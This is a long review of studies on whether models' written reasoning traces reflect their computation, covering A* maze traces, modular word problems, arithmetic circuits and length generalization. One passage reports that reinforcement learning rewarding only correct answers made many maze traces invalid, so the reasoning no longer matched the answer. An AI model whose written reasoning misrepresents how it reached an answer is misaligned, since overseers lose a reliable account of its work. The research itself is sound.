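*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic measures of unfaithful reasoning with human judgements. Of the reasoning that people had labelled unfaithful, 69% led to a wrong answer. The numerical metrics scored 0.63 to 0.67 on right answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but none did detectably better than chance on wrong ones. A language model prompted to judge the reasoning did better, scoring 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. Ye and colleagues selected runs that ended in the right answer, as did Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, so their results may not apply to the runs in which unfaithful reasoning is most common.

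## Can a right answer follow an invalid trace?

Two groups of researchers trained small models on tasks where a program can check each written step against the problem, and both found right answers that followed invalid traces. This can happen because the model didn't use its trace, because an error in the trace did no harm, or because the checker is stricter than the task requires. But when Zhou and colleagues taught addition through algorithmic prompting, they found that every right answer followed correct working.

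### Replaying a search through a maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell is free or a wall, and each move goes up, down, left or right. The stated algorithm is A*, a standard search method from 1968. For each cell it finds, A* adds the number of moves taken so far to an estimate of the number still needed, which here is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Cells it has found but not yet explored go on an open list. A* repeatedly explores the cell on that list with the lowest total, then moves it to a closed list.

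The trace records each operation as a line with the cell's coordinates, the moves so far and the estimate. For example, a small maze might have its start at (1,3), its goal at (2,5), and only two free cells next to the start, (1,4) and (0,3).

| Lines in the trace | What happens when the checker replays them |
|---|---|
| `create 1 3 c0 c3`, `close 1 3 c0 c3` | The start goes on the open list, then on the closed list |
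| `create 1 4 c1 c2`, `create 0 3 c1 c4` | Both free neighbours go on the open list, with totals of 3 and 5 |
| `close 1 4 c1 c2`, `create 1 5 c2 c1` | The search explores (1,4), which has the lower total, and finds (1,5) |
| `close 1 5 c2 c1`, `create 2 5 c3 c0` | The search explores (1,5) and finds the goal |
| `close 2 5 c3 c0` | The search ends with the path (1,3), (1,4), (1,5), (2,5) |

The checker rejects a trace that enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or never closes the goal. It also rejects a trace if the model's final path differs from the one the search led to. However, the errors Valmeekam and colleagues list don't include closing cells in the wrong order. Exploring (0,3) before (1,4) would apparently pass, although choosing the lowest total is what makes the search A*. A "valid" trace is therefore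 a legal search, but not necessarily the one A* would have made.

### Right paths after faulty searches

The models had the architecture of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a smaller vocabulary and random starting weights. One was trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, and another on 500,000 mazes that had randomly placed walls and could contain loops. Every training example gave the maze, a correct A* trace and a correct path.

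On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, the loop-free model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths followed a valid trace. For the random-wall model, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%, so almost one in five of its correct paths followed an invalid trace.

Correct paths with invalid traces were more common on harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 loop-free mazes that took A* between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens to solve. On new mazes in this range, 87.9% of the model's correct paths had valid traces. On mazes that took 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a correct path 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of those paths had valid traces.

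Some errors show that the model didn't simply read its path off the trace. Across five kinds of test maze, 8.2% of the loop-free model's outputs contained a legal search followed by a different path from the one in the trace. The most common fault, in 35.8% of outputs, was a line the checker couldn't parse.

The length of the traces also suggests that the model had not learned A* in general. Among loop-free mazes, those that took A* longer nearly always got longer traces from the model (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Among random-wall mazes, the correlation was 0.02. The researchers also gave the model 100 grids with the start and goal in open space. A* solves these with very little work, but the model solved only five and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

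### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the traces between training examples. Each maze kept its own correct path, but the trace before the path was a search through an unrelated maze. The table shows how often the models found a correct path. None of the models had trained on the caves, which a random walk had carved out of solid wall.

| Training mazes | Training traces | New loop-free mazes | New random-wall mazes | Caves |
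|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | Swapped | 83.3% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Random-wall | Correct | 40.8% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random-wall | Swapped | 45.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces produced no valid traces, yet they did about as well as the other models on loop-free mazes and much better on some of the other mazes. The random-wall model kept its advantage when the researchers repeated the training with different starting weights and with a different shuffle of the traces.

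In a smaller experiment, swapping some of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping all of them brought it back up. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent, not correct. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), which also trained models on shortest-path searches, gives this some support. In its experiments, unsystematic traces were harder for a model to predict and led to worse results on new problems. A swapped trace is still a systematic search, but of the wrong maze. Another possibility is that a model trained only on swapped traces learns to ignore them, whereas one trained on a mixture can't distinguish the traces it should rely on from those it should ignore.

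The models then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths, whether or not the trace was valid. The model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on that kind of maze, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The loop-free model improved from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its traces stayed about 98% valid.

Much of the damage came from one type of error. Across all five kinds of maze, the random-wall model's first fault was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list in 40.2% of outputs, up from 18.0%. The model may have begun to leave out "create" lines that it didn't need, which would make the trace invalid without making the search useless.

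### Checking a word problem

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments with word problems. Two of the team had also worked on the maze study. The word problems came from iGSM, a program that generates school-style questions and records which quantities depend on which. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 23, and 21+18 is 16.

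In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs there are in each salt marsh. The problem also mentions walruses, which don't affect the answer.

| Quantity | Working |
|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 = 21 |
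| Salivary glands per manatee | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 16 |
| Organs per marsh | 21 × 16 = 14 |

The checker tests whether the trace uses only names it has already defined, whether each step uses exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the last step gives the quantity in the question. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic test. Using the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands in the fourth step would fail the input test, even though both are 21.

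This checker also misses some errors, because it doesn't test how a step combines its inputs. In one trace, a model multiplied the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile, and the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard. The checker passed the trace, though the answer was wrong.

### How right answers survive faulty steps

Puduppully and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. A model trained on correct traces had a rounded accuracy of 100.0% on new problems in this range. Accuracy was 98.8% on problems with exactly 15 operations, 83.3% with 20 and 58.0% with 23. The share of right answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23.

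At 23 operations, 750 right answers had invalid traces. Just over half of these traces, 384, were well formed and had correct arithmetic, so a reader would have had to compare them with the problem to find the mistake. Nearly all the rest contained something the checker couldn't parse, and none failed because of an arithmetic mistake.

It would be easy to conclude that the answers came loose from the traces as the problems got harder. The full counts suggest otherwise.

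| Calculated from the counts | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that were invalid | 1% | 20% | 58% |
| Right answers after a valid trace | 99.5% | 96% | 94% |
| Right answers after an invalid trace | 41% | 32% | 32% |

The chance of a right answer after an invalid trace didn't rise with length. Invalid traces simply became much more common. And at every length, the model was far more likely to be right after a valid trace, as you would expect if it was using what it wrote. (Some problems may also be harder both to write out and to answer, so the gap alone doesn't prove this.)

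Puduppully and colleagues also worked out why the answers were still right. In 377 of the 750 traces, a step used the wrong input. In 234 of these, the step still produced the right value. In one problem, for example, the model should have added 7 to the number of organs in each owl but added it to the number of cells instead, and both numbers were 0. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. In 20, the error reached the last step but happened not to change the answer, and in four the model never used the wrong value again.

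In these cases, the right answer still follows from the faulty steps. The model misapplied the stated algorithm, but its mistakes happened not to change the answer. This is unusually likely in iGSM because there are only 23 possible values, and multiplying by zero can remove the effect of every earlier mistake. About 15% of the problems have 0 as their answer. Far fewer mistakes would cancel out in longer calculations with ordinary numbers.

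### Does a tidy trace show planning?

Even a valid trace may not show which rule produced it. The researchers who built iGSM took it as evidence of planning that their models computed only the quantities a question needed, but the training traces also left out everything unnecessary. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% of its traces at 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

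Every training question asked for the quantity at the end of the chain of dependencies, so a model could look selective by computing towards the end of the chain regardless of the question. To test this, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of problems with 20 operations but asked for a different quantity. The share of right answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps belonged to the chain for the original question.

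The researchers conclude that the lack of unnecessary steps comes from how iGSM poses its questions. The unnecessary steps that do appear show that the model has some habit of following the old chain. But even in the harder version, more than 90% of right answers had no unnecessary steps, so the model was mostly responding to the new question.

### Scrambled steps

Some traces fail the check but still contain enough information to reach the right answer. Puduppully and colleagues took the first 10% of the sentences in each training trace, rounded to whole sentences, and shuffled their tokens. The model learned to write a jumbled block followed by normal steps. All of its traces were invalid, but it answered 98.5% of 15-operation problems and 60.1% of 23-operation problems correctly, about the same as the model trained on clean traces.

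A right answer is still plausible after a jumbled block because most of the trace is in order. The first sentence also defines a quantity that doesn't depend on any other, so the model can often find its value in the problem. Later steps can also use values from the jumbled block. In one example from a model trained with 30% of the sentences scrambled, they used 13 and 22 from the block, and both were correct.

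More scrambling lowered accuracy further. At 15 operations, accuracy was 74.9% with 30% of the sentences scrambled and 42.9% with half of them scrambled, while a model trained without traces scored 24.7%. The written text clearly helped the models with scrambled traces, even though no reader could have followed the first part of it.

### A direct route that runs out

Swapped traces, by contrast, contain nothing about the problem. One model trained on them was asked how many bones a shark had. It wrote three lines about canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings, then gave the correct answer, 11. On a question about newts and skinks, it wrote almost the same three lines and again answered correctly.

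This model answered 81.7% of problems correctly across the training range, but most of the test problems were short, and its accuracy fell steeply on longer ones. The average alone therefore doesn't show that the content of a trace hardly matters.

| Operations | Correct traces | Swapped traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 7 | 100.0% | 82.3% | 94.4% |
| 9 | 100.0% | 56.7% | 72.9% |
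| 11 | 100.0% | 29.7% | 48.9% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 16.5% | 18.0% |

At 15 operations, the swapped-trace model's accuracy was not far above the roughly 15% it would get by always answering 0. Training it on traces with the same number of operations as the real ones made almost no difference.

The swapped-trace model most likely solved short problems internally while writing irrelevant text, but failed when a problem needed more dependent steps than it could compute this way. The model without traces showed the same pattern and did better than the swapped-trace model at every length from five operations up. The irrelevant text therefore didn't help, and learning to write it may have hurt performance.

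Only the correct traces made long problems solvable, which agrees with the necessity argument. Tests on short problems can therefore badly understate how much a model depends on its trace.

### Why the mazes don't fit

The maze models trained on swapped traces found a correct path on 83.3% of loop-free mazes, compared with 10.0% for the model trained without traces. The swapped traces were therefore of some use, and a direct route from maze to answer doesn't explain the result alone.

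Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of unfamiliar test differ because a new type of maze has a different layout on a grid of the same size, whereas a longer word problem needs more serial steps. This could explain why the swapped-trace models could handle cave mazes, but not why the irrelevant traces helped on familiar mazes.

The form of the answer may also matter. A model writes the path through a maze one cell at a time, so the answer itself provides written steps. The answer to a word problem is one number, so without a useful trace the model has to do nearly all the work before it writes anything relevant.

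But the model without traces also wrote out its paths, and it mostly failed. It may have had the capacity to do the task but had trouble learning it. A search trace from another maze still contains many moves between neighbouring cells, so it could teach a model starting from random weights which coordinates are next to each other. The extra text might also give the network room for parallel computation, as filler tokens do. Training a model on meaningless filler of the same length would have helped to separate these explanations, but Valmeekam and colleagues didn't do this.

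Training on swapped traces sometimes works better than training on correct ones because a model that relies on its trace does worse when the trace goes wrong, while a model that ignores its trace only has to reach the end of it. Across the five kinds of maze, the checker couldn't parse 31.1% of outputs from the random-wall model trained on correct traces, but only 4.5% from the one trained on swapped traces.

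Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest a more general explanation, which they call speculative, that the written tokens act as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can find meaning in them. This is compatible with the maze results, but it doesn't explain why a particular text should help, or why irrelevant traces helped with mazes and not with word problems.

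*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) describes the wider dispute as being about whether written reasoning works because of the facts and intermediate values in the text or because of the extra computation. The paper favors the first explanation, which seems right for long iGSM problems, but the maze experiments leave more room for the second.

### Do the results carry over to larger models?

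Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the maze experiment on Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, using 50,000 loop-free mazes and traces in structured English. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models, but the figures look more like those for word problems.

| Fine-tuned on | Loop-free mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
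| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces and paths | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces and paths | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Swapped traces did greatly improve on the original model, which solved only 1.3% of loop-free mazes. But training on paths alone did slightly better still on loop-free mazes and much better on caves, so the swapped traces themselves seem to have added nothing. Correct traces, on the other hand, made a large difference on mazes with long corridors. (Valmeekam and colleagues note that Qwen3-8B may already have learned to solve mazes in its earlier training.)

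After training on correct traces, the larger model produced a valid trace before every right path on the first two kinds of maze. On caves, only 33.7% of its right paths followed a valid trace. The model was therefore much more reliable on mazes like those it had trained on, but it could still reach a right answer after an invalid trace when the mazes looked different.

In another experiment, however, the same group found the opposite. Kambhampati and colleagues report that pretrained Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned to answer questions gave more right answers when trained on incorrect traces than on correct ones. Pretrained models may be able to answer many such questions directly, in which case the traces would have been mostly unnecessary.

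Puduppully and colleagues say that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network, and that they didn't measure whether a trace records the computation behind the answer. They also warn against extending results from small models and artificial problems to the most advanced systems. Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, had already criticised the original iGSM study because its training and test problems were extremely unnatural. He was objecting to claims that the models had learned to reason, but the same caution applies to claims that they hadn't.

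Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) collected reactions to this line of research. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed an earlier critical study by Apple, saying its results came from a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have. His argument doesn't address the maze or iGSM experiments. However, all the researchers the magazine interviewed accepted that failures in smaller models may not carry over to the newest ones.

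Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubted that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful reasoning. The random-wall maze model's results are consistent with his doubt, but the loop-free maze model kept its traces valid under the same kind of reward. Outside researchers can't easily settle the question for the leading commercial models because, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning.

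## What computes each single step?

A correct trace of long addition shows what the model wrote at each step but not how the model computed it. In the scratchpad for 29+57, the format fixes the order of the columns and what is carried from one to the next, but the model never writes the sum 9+7=16. It produces the 6 in one forward pass and the carry of 1 in another a few tokens later, and the two passes needn't use the same method. The model could get the 6 from a table of last digits, and the 1 from a rough estimate that 9 and 7 make more than ten. Claude 3.5 Haiku combined two methods like these to add 36 and 59, and they would produce a valid trace here.

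So the explain–execute gap can reappear inside a single step, although a step this small leaves much less room for it.

### Adding without writing anything down

Much of what researchers know about how models do arithmetic without written steps comes from models that give the answer directly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple properties of a problem and raise the probability of answers that fit. For example, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05". The team classified it under two heuristics, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for a pattern in the result's digits. It also promotes 948 and 891, which have no obvious connection with 5, so each neuron's contribution is noisy. The model gets the right answer when enough neurons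 promote it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly structure in the three models they studied. The activations for numbers lie on a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. Distance along the helix can represent a number's size, and the angle around it can represent a remainder, such as the last digit. Adding then works like moving the hand of a clock with ten marks. Moving 6 marks from zero and then 9 more brings the hand to 5, the last digit of 15.

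In the model studied most closely, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for the two numbers into one for the sum. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads then turn that helix into the answer. At some layers, a helix formula with nine parameters fitted the activations better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

The two accounts may be compatible, because a neuron that responds to one part of a helix could look like a heuristic for a range or a last digit. Neither account involves a carry passing from column to column.

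Small networks trained only on addition can work more like the textbook method. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer model that adds five-digit numbers. It handles each digit position in a separate stream, using subtasks that add two digits, detect a carry and detect a pair that sums to 9. The model can pass a carry through one such pair but not several in a row. A second model, trained from a different random start and with a different answer format, used the same subtasks and had the same weakness.

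The two-layer models in Kruthoff (2024), *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, added three-digit numbers perfectly. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column and separates totals of ten or more from smaller ones. In the second layer, attention determines which columns receive a carry, and the MLP adds it. When Kruthoff disabled that MLP and tested sums in which a carry runs through two columns, the network did the rest of the sum but left out the carries. Nearly all the tens and hundreds digits were wrong, and adding 1 to each corrected 100% of the tens digits and 88% of the hundreds digits.

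With the right training, a network can therefore run something close to the carry algorithm in a single pass. Kruthoff found only suggestive evidence of the same arrangement in three language models with 7 billion parameters.

### Looking one digit ahead

A model that answers directly normally writes the highest digit first, whereas long addition finds that digit last. The first digit of 147+255 depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that pretrained models predict such a carry using only the next column to the right.

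Let $t$ be the sum of the two digits in that next column, without any carry into it. The carry $c$ out of the column then has two possible values, depending on whether a 1 comes in:

$$c \in \left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor, \left\lfloor \frac{t+1}{10} \right\rfloor \right\}$$

The brackets mean "round down". If the two values are the same, looking one column ahead is enough. They differ only when $t$ is 9, and the model then has to guess.

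| Sum | Tens digits | Possible carry into the hundreds | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147+293 = 440 | 4+9 = 13 | 1 either way | 1+2+1 = 4, correct |
| 147+255 = 402 | 4+5 = 9 | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4, a guess |

In the second sum, 7+5 makes 12, so a 1 carries to the tens column. That brings the tens to 10, which carries another 1 to the hundreds. A model that uses only the 4 and the 5 misses this second carry, and it can't change the hundreds digit once it has written a 3. Baeumel and colleagues noticed that when models wrongly began 246+155 with a 3, they tended to write 391, which is closer than 301 to the correct answer of 401.

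Two experiments support the proposal. Baeumel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the digits of the answer from the activations of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2 models as the models wrote the first digit. The classifiers identified the ones digit less than 24% of the time at every layer, so the activations seemed to contain little information about it.

In Gemma-2-9B, the team also ran 347+231, which has no carry, but gave the neurons associated with the tens digit the activity they had in 347+482, where the tens column carries. The probability that the answer started with 5, the correct digit, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. The tens-digit neurons therefore supply the carry to the hundreds digit.

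The evidence that the limit is exactly one digit is weaker. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model with this limit would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they count all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. A total of 9 is the most common and occurs in one column in ten, so a model that guesses on those columns should be right about 95% of the time. Without examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B scored 92.2% and Mistral-7B 94.0%, but Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%, above both predictions.

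Mistral also did better than guessing on the difficult sums. When the tens digits added up to 9, it got 77% of answers completely right with a cascading carry and 71% with no carry, so some information from the ones column must have reached the first digit.

*How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same gradual weakening inside Mistral-7B, where different attention heads handle carries from different distances. Copying in activations from a sum with a carry raised the probability of the carried digit by up to 52 points when the carry came from the next column, but by only about 2 points when it came from two columns away.

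The limit seems to come from training. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on sums with long carry chains, the model got 99.7% of sums right when a carry ran through four columns. It kept its old mechanism for short carries and developed new attention heads, one of which attends directly to the column where the carry starts. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes a small model that sorts columns by whether they produce a carry, might produce one or can't, then combines the results before it writes the first digit.

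With a scratchpad, the model doesn't need to look ahead for carries. For 147+255, it writes 7+5=12, then 4+5+1=10, then 1+2+1=4. Each step needs only the digits in one column and any carry already written down. Two ordinary additions now handle the cascading carry that made the direct method fail, though the model still has to work out 7+5 without writing anything down.

### Sums of up to a hundred digits

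Larger models also fail at addition when they don't write out the steps. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models on pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits, using 100 random sums at each length. The prompt asked for the sum and added "Write just the answer," so the results don't show how well these models would do with a scratchpad.

Every model that worked without a calculator became less accurate as the number of digits grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Most of the mistakes were of two kinds.

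| Model | Share of its errors explained by the two kinds | More common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Borderline carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

In a misalignment, the model adds digits from the wrong columns. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. Shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so Bie and colleagues would count an answer that begins 567900 as misaligned.

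A borderline carry error occurs when a column totals exactly 9 and the model carries anyway, or totals exactly 10 and the model doesn't carry. The lookahead limit predicts only some of these errors. It predicts starting the answer to 147+255=402 with a 3, because the tens column reaches 10 only after it receives a carry. It doesn't predict starting the answer to 147+248=395 with a 4. The tens column there totals 9 with its carry, but a model that looked one column ahead would get 4+4=8, which can't produce a carry even if one comes in. A rough estimate of the sum's size could fail in both cases, since 402 and 395 are both close to 400.

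GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length was divisible by three. Its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so other lengths end with a shorter group. Long addition works the same way for 60 digits as for 61, so this pattern suggests the model was doing something else. The borderline errors looked largely independent from one carry to the next, which matters for how errors build up in long runs.

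Bie and colleagues describe the systems they tested as reasoning models but don't report whether hidden reasoning was switched on, so some answers may have come after written work that the user couldn't see. Newer models have replaced all three in the table.

### Circuits that follow the written loop

In models trained to write their steps, the internal mechanism can be much closer to the stated algorithm. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained very small transformers, with two layers and one attention head in each, to write every intermediate state of a simple loop. For parity, the model sees the bits, a marker for the end of the input, and the running parities it has written so far. Suppose the bits are 1 0 1 1 and it has written 1 1 0. Leaving aside a first token that names the task, it finds the fourth parity as follows:

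1. The first attention head locates the end marker, which is the fifth token. The last written parity is the eighth.
2. The first MLP uses these positions to work out which bit comes next: 8 − 5 + 1 = 4.
3. The second attention head fetches the fourth bit, which is 1. The last written parity, 0, is already available at the current position.
4. The second MLP combines the 0 and the 1 into the new parity, 1.

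Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. Accuracy stayed perfect when they blocked every attention route except the two lookups, but fell almost to chance when they blocked either lookup.

The loop and the rule were also in separate parts of the network. The researchers took a model that had learned to copy bits and retrained only its second MLP on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the training data. The attention heads did not need retraining because both tasks need the next bit and differ only in how they use it.

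The trained network therefore fetches the same two things the written algorithm uses, the last state and the next input. But a model can write a correct parity trace without an iteration head. Models with less internal capacity sometimes learned a different lookup that attended only to every second position. A one-layer model also learned to write correct parities, although an iteration head needs two layers.

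In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how a network applies the rule. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on three tasks, each with 60 possible states. One task was to track certain rearrangements of five objects. At every step, the model combines the last state with the next move and writes the new state. Of the 3,600 combinations of state and move, 60 lead to each new state.

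Attention again brings the next move to the position of the last written state. MLPs in the final layers then compute the new state. In the last layer, the researchers could assign 90% of the neurons to individual states, because each neuron was active mainly for combinations of state and move that lead to its state. For pairs of prompts, they also divided the number of neurons active in both by the number active in either. This ratio was close to 1 when the prompts led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different ones. That pattern is what you would expect of an automaton, a machine whose next state depends only on its current state and the next input.

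Replacing an earlier state with a false one made almost no difference, but a false last state reduced the accuracy of the next step to 0.017. A model that applies the rule to the false state should get the next step wrong, because in these tasks the same move never takes two different states to the same place. But a model that picked one of the 60 states at random would also be right about 0.017 of the time. The score is consistent with both explanations, although the neurons' behaviour makes the first more likely.

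How closely the model's computation matches the written loop depends on the training traces. When Zhang and colleagues included false last states in training, accuracy after such an error rose to 0.896. The activations now contained the true previous state, which the model had apparently recovered from its earlier computation, so it had become more robust by relying less on the written text. In another experiment, the training traces left out steps at random. At each step, the activations then contained the next state and the two after it, so the model was computing further ahead than the written loop does.

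These models were small and trained on narrow tasks, so a large general model may not have such clean circuits. It could fetch the correct column and carry digit for each step but still add 9 and 7 with a bag of heuristics.

### How large should a step be?

If a model makes its mistakes in the unwritten work, one remedy is to give it less to do in each step. Zhou and colleagues had to choose a step size when they taught multiplication in a prompt. They could break the product of two *n*-digit numbers into *n*² single-digit products, or multiply one whole number by each digit of the other, which takes only *n* steps but makes each step harder.

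They tested how well the model could multiply a single digit by a longer number without examples, and found that accuracy fell sharply when the longer number had more than three digits. So they let the model do products up to that size directly and split longer numbers into groups. For 7×48,362, it would multiply 7×48=336 and 7×362=2,534, then add 336,000 and 2,534 to get 338,534. They based the step size on what this model could already do, and the prompt supplied a procedure for combining the results.

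Training is more likely to cover every case of a smaller step, because there are fewer cases. A table of single-digit products has 100 entries, while a table of products of one digit and a number below 1,000 has 10,000. Smaller steps also put more intermediate results on the page, where later steps can use them and a checker can find the first mistake. A step that depends on only two digits and a carry is also less likely to need several unwritten operations in sequence.

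But more steps also mean more text to copy and more chances for error, so dividing a step helps only if the smaller steps are accurate enough to make up for their number. Zhou and colleagues found that most errors with their addition prompt occurred in the early steps, where the model still had the most digits to process.

However small the steps, some of the work always remains unwritten. You could replace 9+7=16 with counting from 10 to 16, but the model would then have to produce the right number after 12 and stop after seven counts. You could also write down a tally of the counts, but the model would still have to update it, compare it with 7 and determine whether to stop. A forward pass has to process and apply each extra instruction. Even the parity loop, which writes a single bit at each step, needs an unwritten subtraction to find its place in the input.

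Bie and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which usually wrote a short Python program to add the numbers. It was much more accurate, but it still made mistakes when it didn't use the program or miscopied the program's answer.

The unwritten computation within each step doesn't stop a model from running the stated algorithm, since long addition doesn't prescribe how to add two digits. A researcher could test the model on all two hundred combinations of two digits and a carry. But passing that test in short sums wouldn't show that the model can add digits correctly in the fortieth column of a long sum, where it has to find the right digits among many more.

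## What does success on longer inputs show about the procedure learned?

Long addition uses the same rule in the fortieth column as in the first. A model that has learned the rule from short sums should therefore also get longer ones right, while a model that has learned something specific to short sums should fail. Success on inputs longer than any in the training data or the prompt is called length generalization, and many researchers treat it as a test of whether a model has learned the true algorithm.

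A model that fails on longer inputs may still have learned the rule, because it may have lost its place or made a slip. If it gets 99.9% of columns right, random slips will still make nearly two-thirds of its thousand-digit additions wrong. Success doesn't show that the model learned the rule either, because a different procedure may give the same output on every input tested.

### Losing the place

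Algorithmic prompting and Nye and colleagues' scratchpads both worked on sums somewhat longer than their examples. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that this didn't hold for other tasks. They fine-tuned versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters. One task was parity, with strings of up to about 20 bits in training and up to 40 in testing. Another was running short programs that set variables to true or false, with 3 to 8 lines in training and up to 19 in testing. Models that gave only the answer were nearly perfect at the trained lengths but got much worse beyond them, and the larger models did no better.

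Models can also fail when the input length stays the same. In one experiment, every string had 30 bits and only the number of ones varied. After training on strings with 10 to 20 ones, a model was always right within that range but did no better than guessing outside it. Keeping a running parity would work for any number of ones. Anil and colleagues think the model instead counted the ones in parallel. If it had learned only which counts from 10 to 20 are odd, it would have to guess the parity of a string with 23 ones.

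The models still failed on longer strings, even in the first few steps, after being trained to write the running parity after each bit, which should have prevented this. The first ten parities of a 40-bit string depend only on its first ten bits, as in a ten-bit string, so the models had already practised those steps. They were probably reading the wrong bit, since combining a parity with a bit is no harder in a longer string.

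Anil and colleagues added dummy symbols to the input and the scratchpad to keep the number of tokens constant and the next bit at a distance the model had seen in training. The padding helped, but the models still made many mistakes. The researchers attribute these mainly to the irrelevant tokens surrounding the one the model needs. The mistakes are therefore evidence that the models did not reliably compute the step as a whole, but not specifically that they failed to learn the parity rule.

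The largest LaMDA model, with 128 billion parameters, did much better without fine-tuning when the prompt contained a few short worked examples. Anil and colleagues rephrased parity as a series of coin flips, and the model often followed the pattern correctly for up to 20 flips. Each event has a number and a person's name, as in "(4) Then Williams flips", and the step for that event repeats both. The model can find the next event by its label, which a bare string of bits doesn't provide.

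The labels don't explain everything, because fine-tuning on the same coin problems without examples in the prompt made the model worse at the longer lengths. When the researchers fine-tuned it with examples in the prompt, its error rate stayed roughly constant from the first step to the last, as you would expect if the model applied one rule throughout with occasional slips. On the variable task, however, adding examples to the prompt made little difference to the fine-tuned model. Anil and colleagues conclude that scratchpads in the prompt extend to arbitrary lengths, but results on 20 flips are limited evidence for that.

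### Familiar pieces of a computation

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models solve a new problem by recognising parts of its computation that they have seen before. They drew each calculation as a graph, with arrows from the values used in each step to the value it produces. For 7×49, arrows run from 7 and 9 to 63, from 63 to its carry of 6, and from 28 and that carry to 34.

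"Faith and Fate" fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, with and without scratchpads. The model was nearly perfect on problems of the trained sizes but failed on larger ones. Training for much longer on multiplication didn't help, with or without scratchpads.

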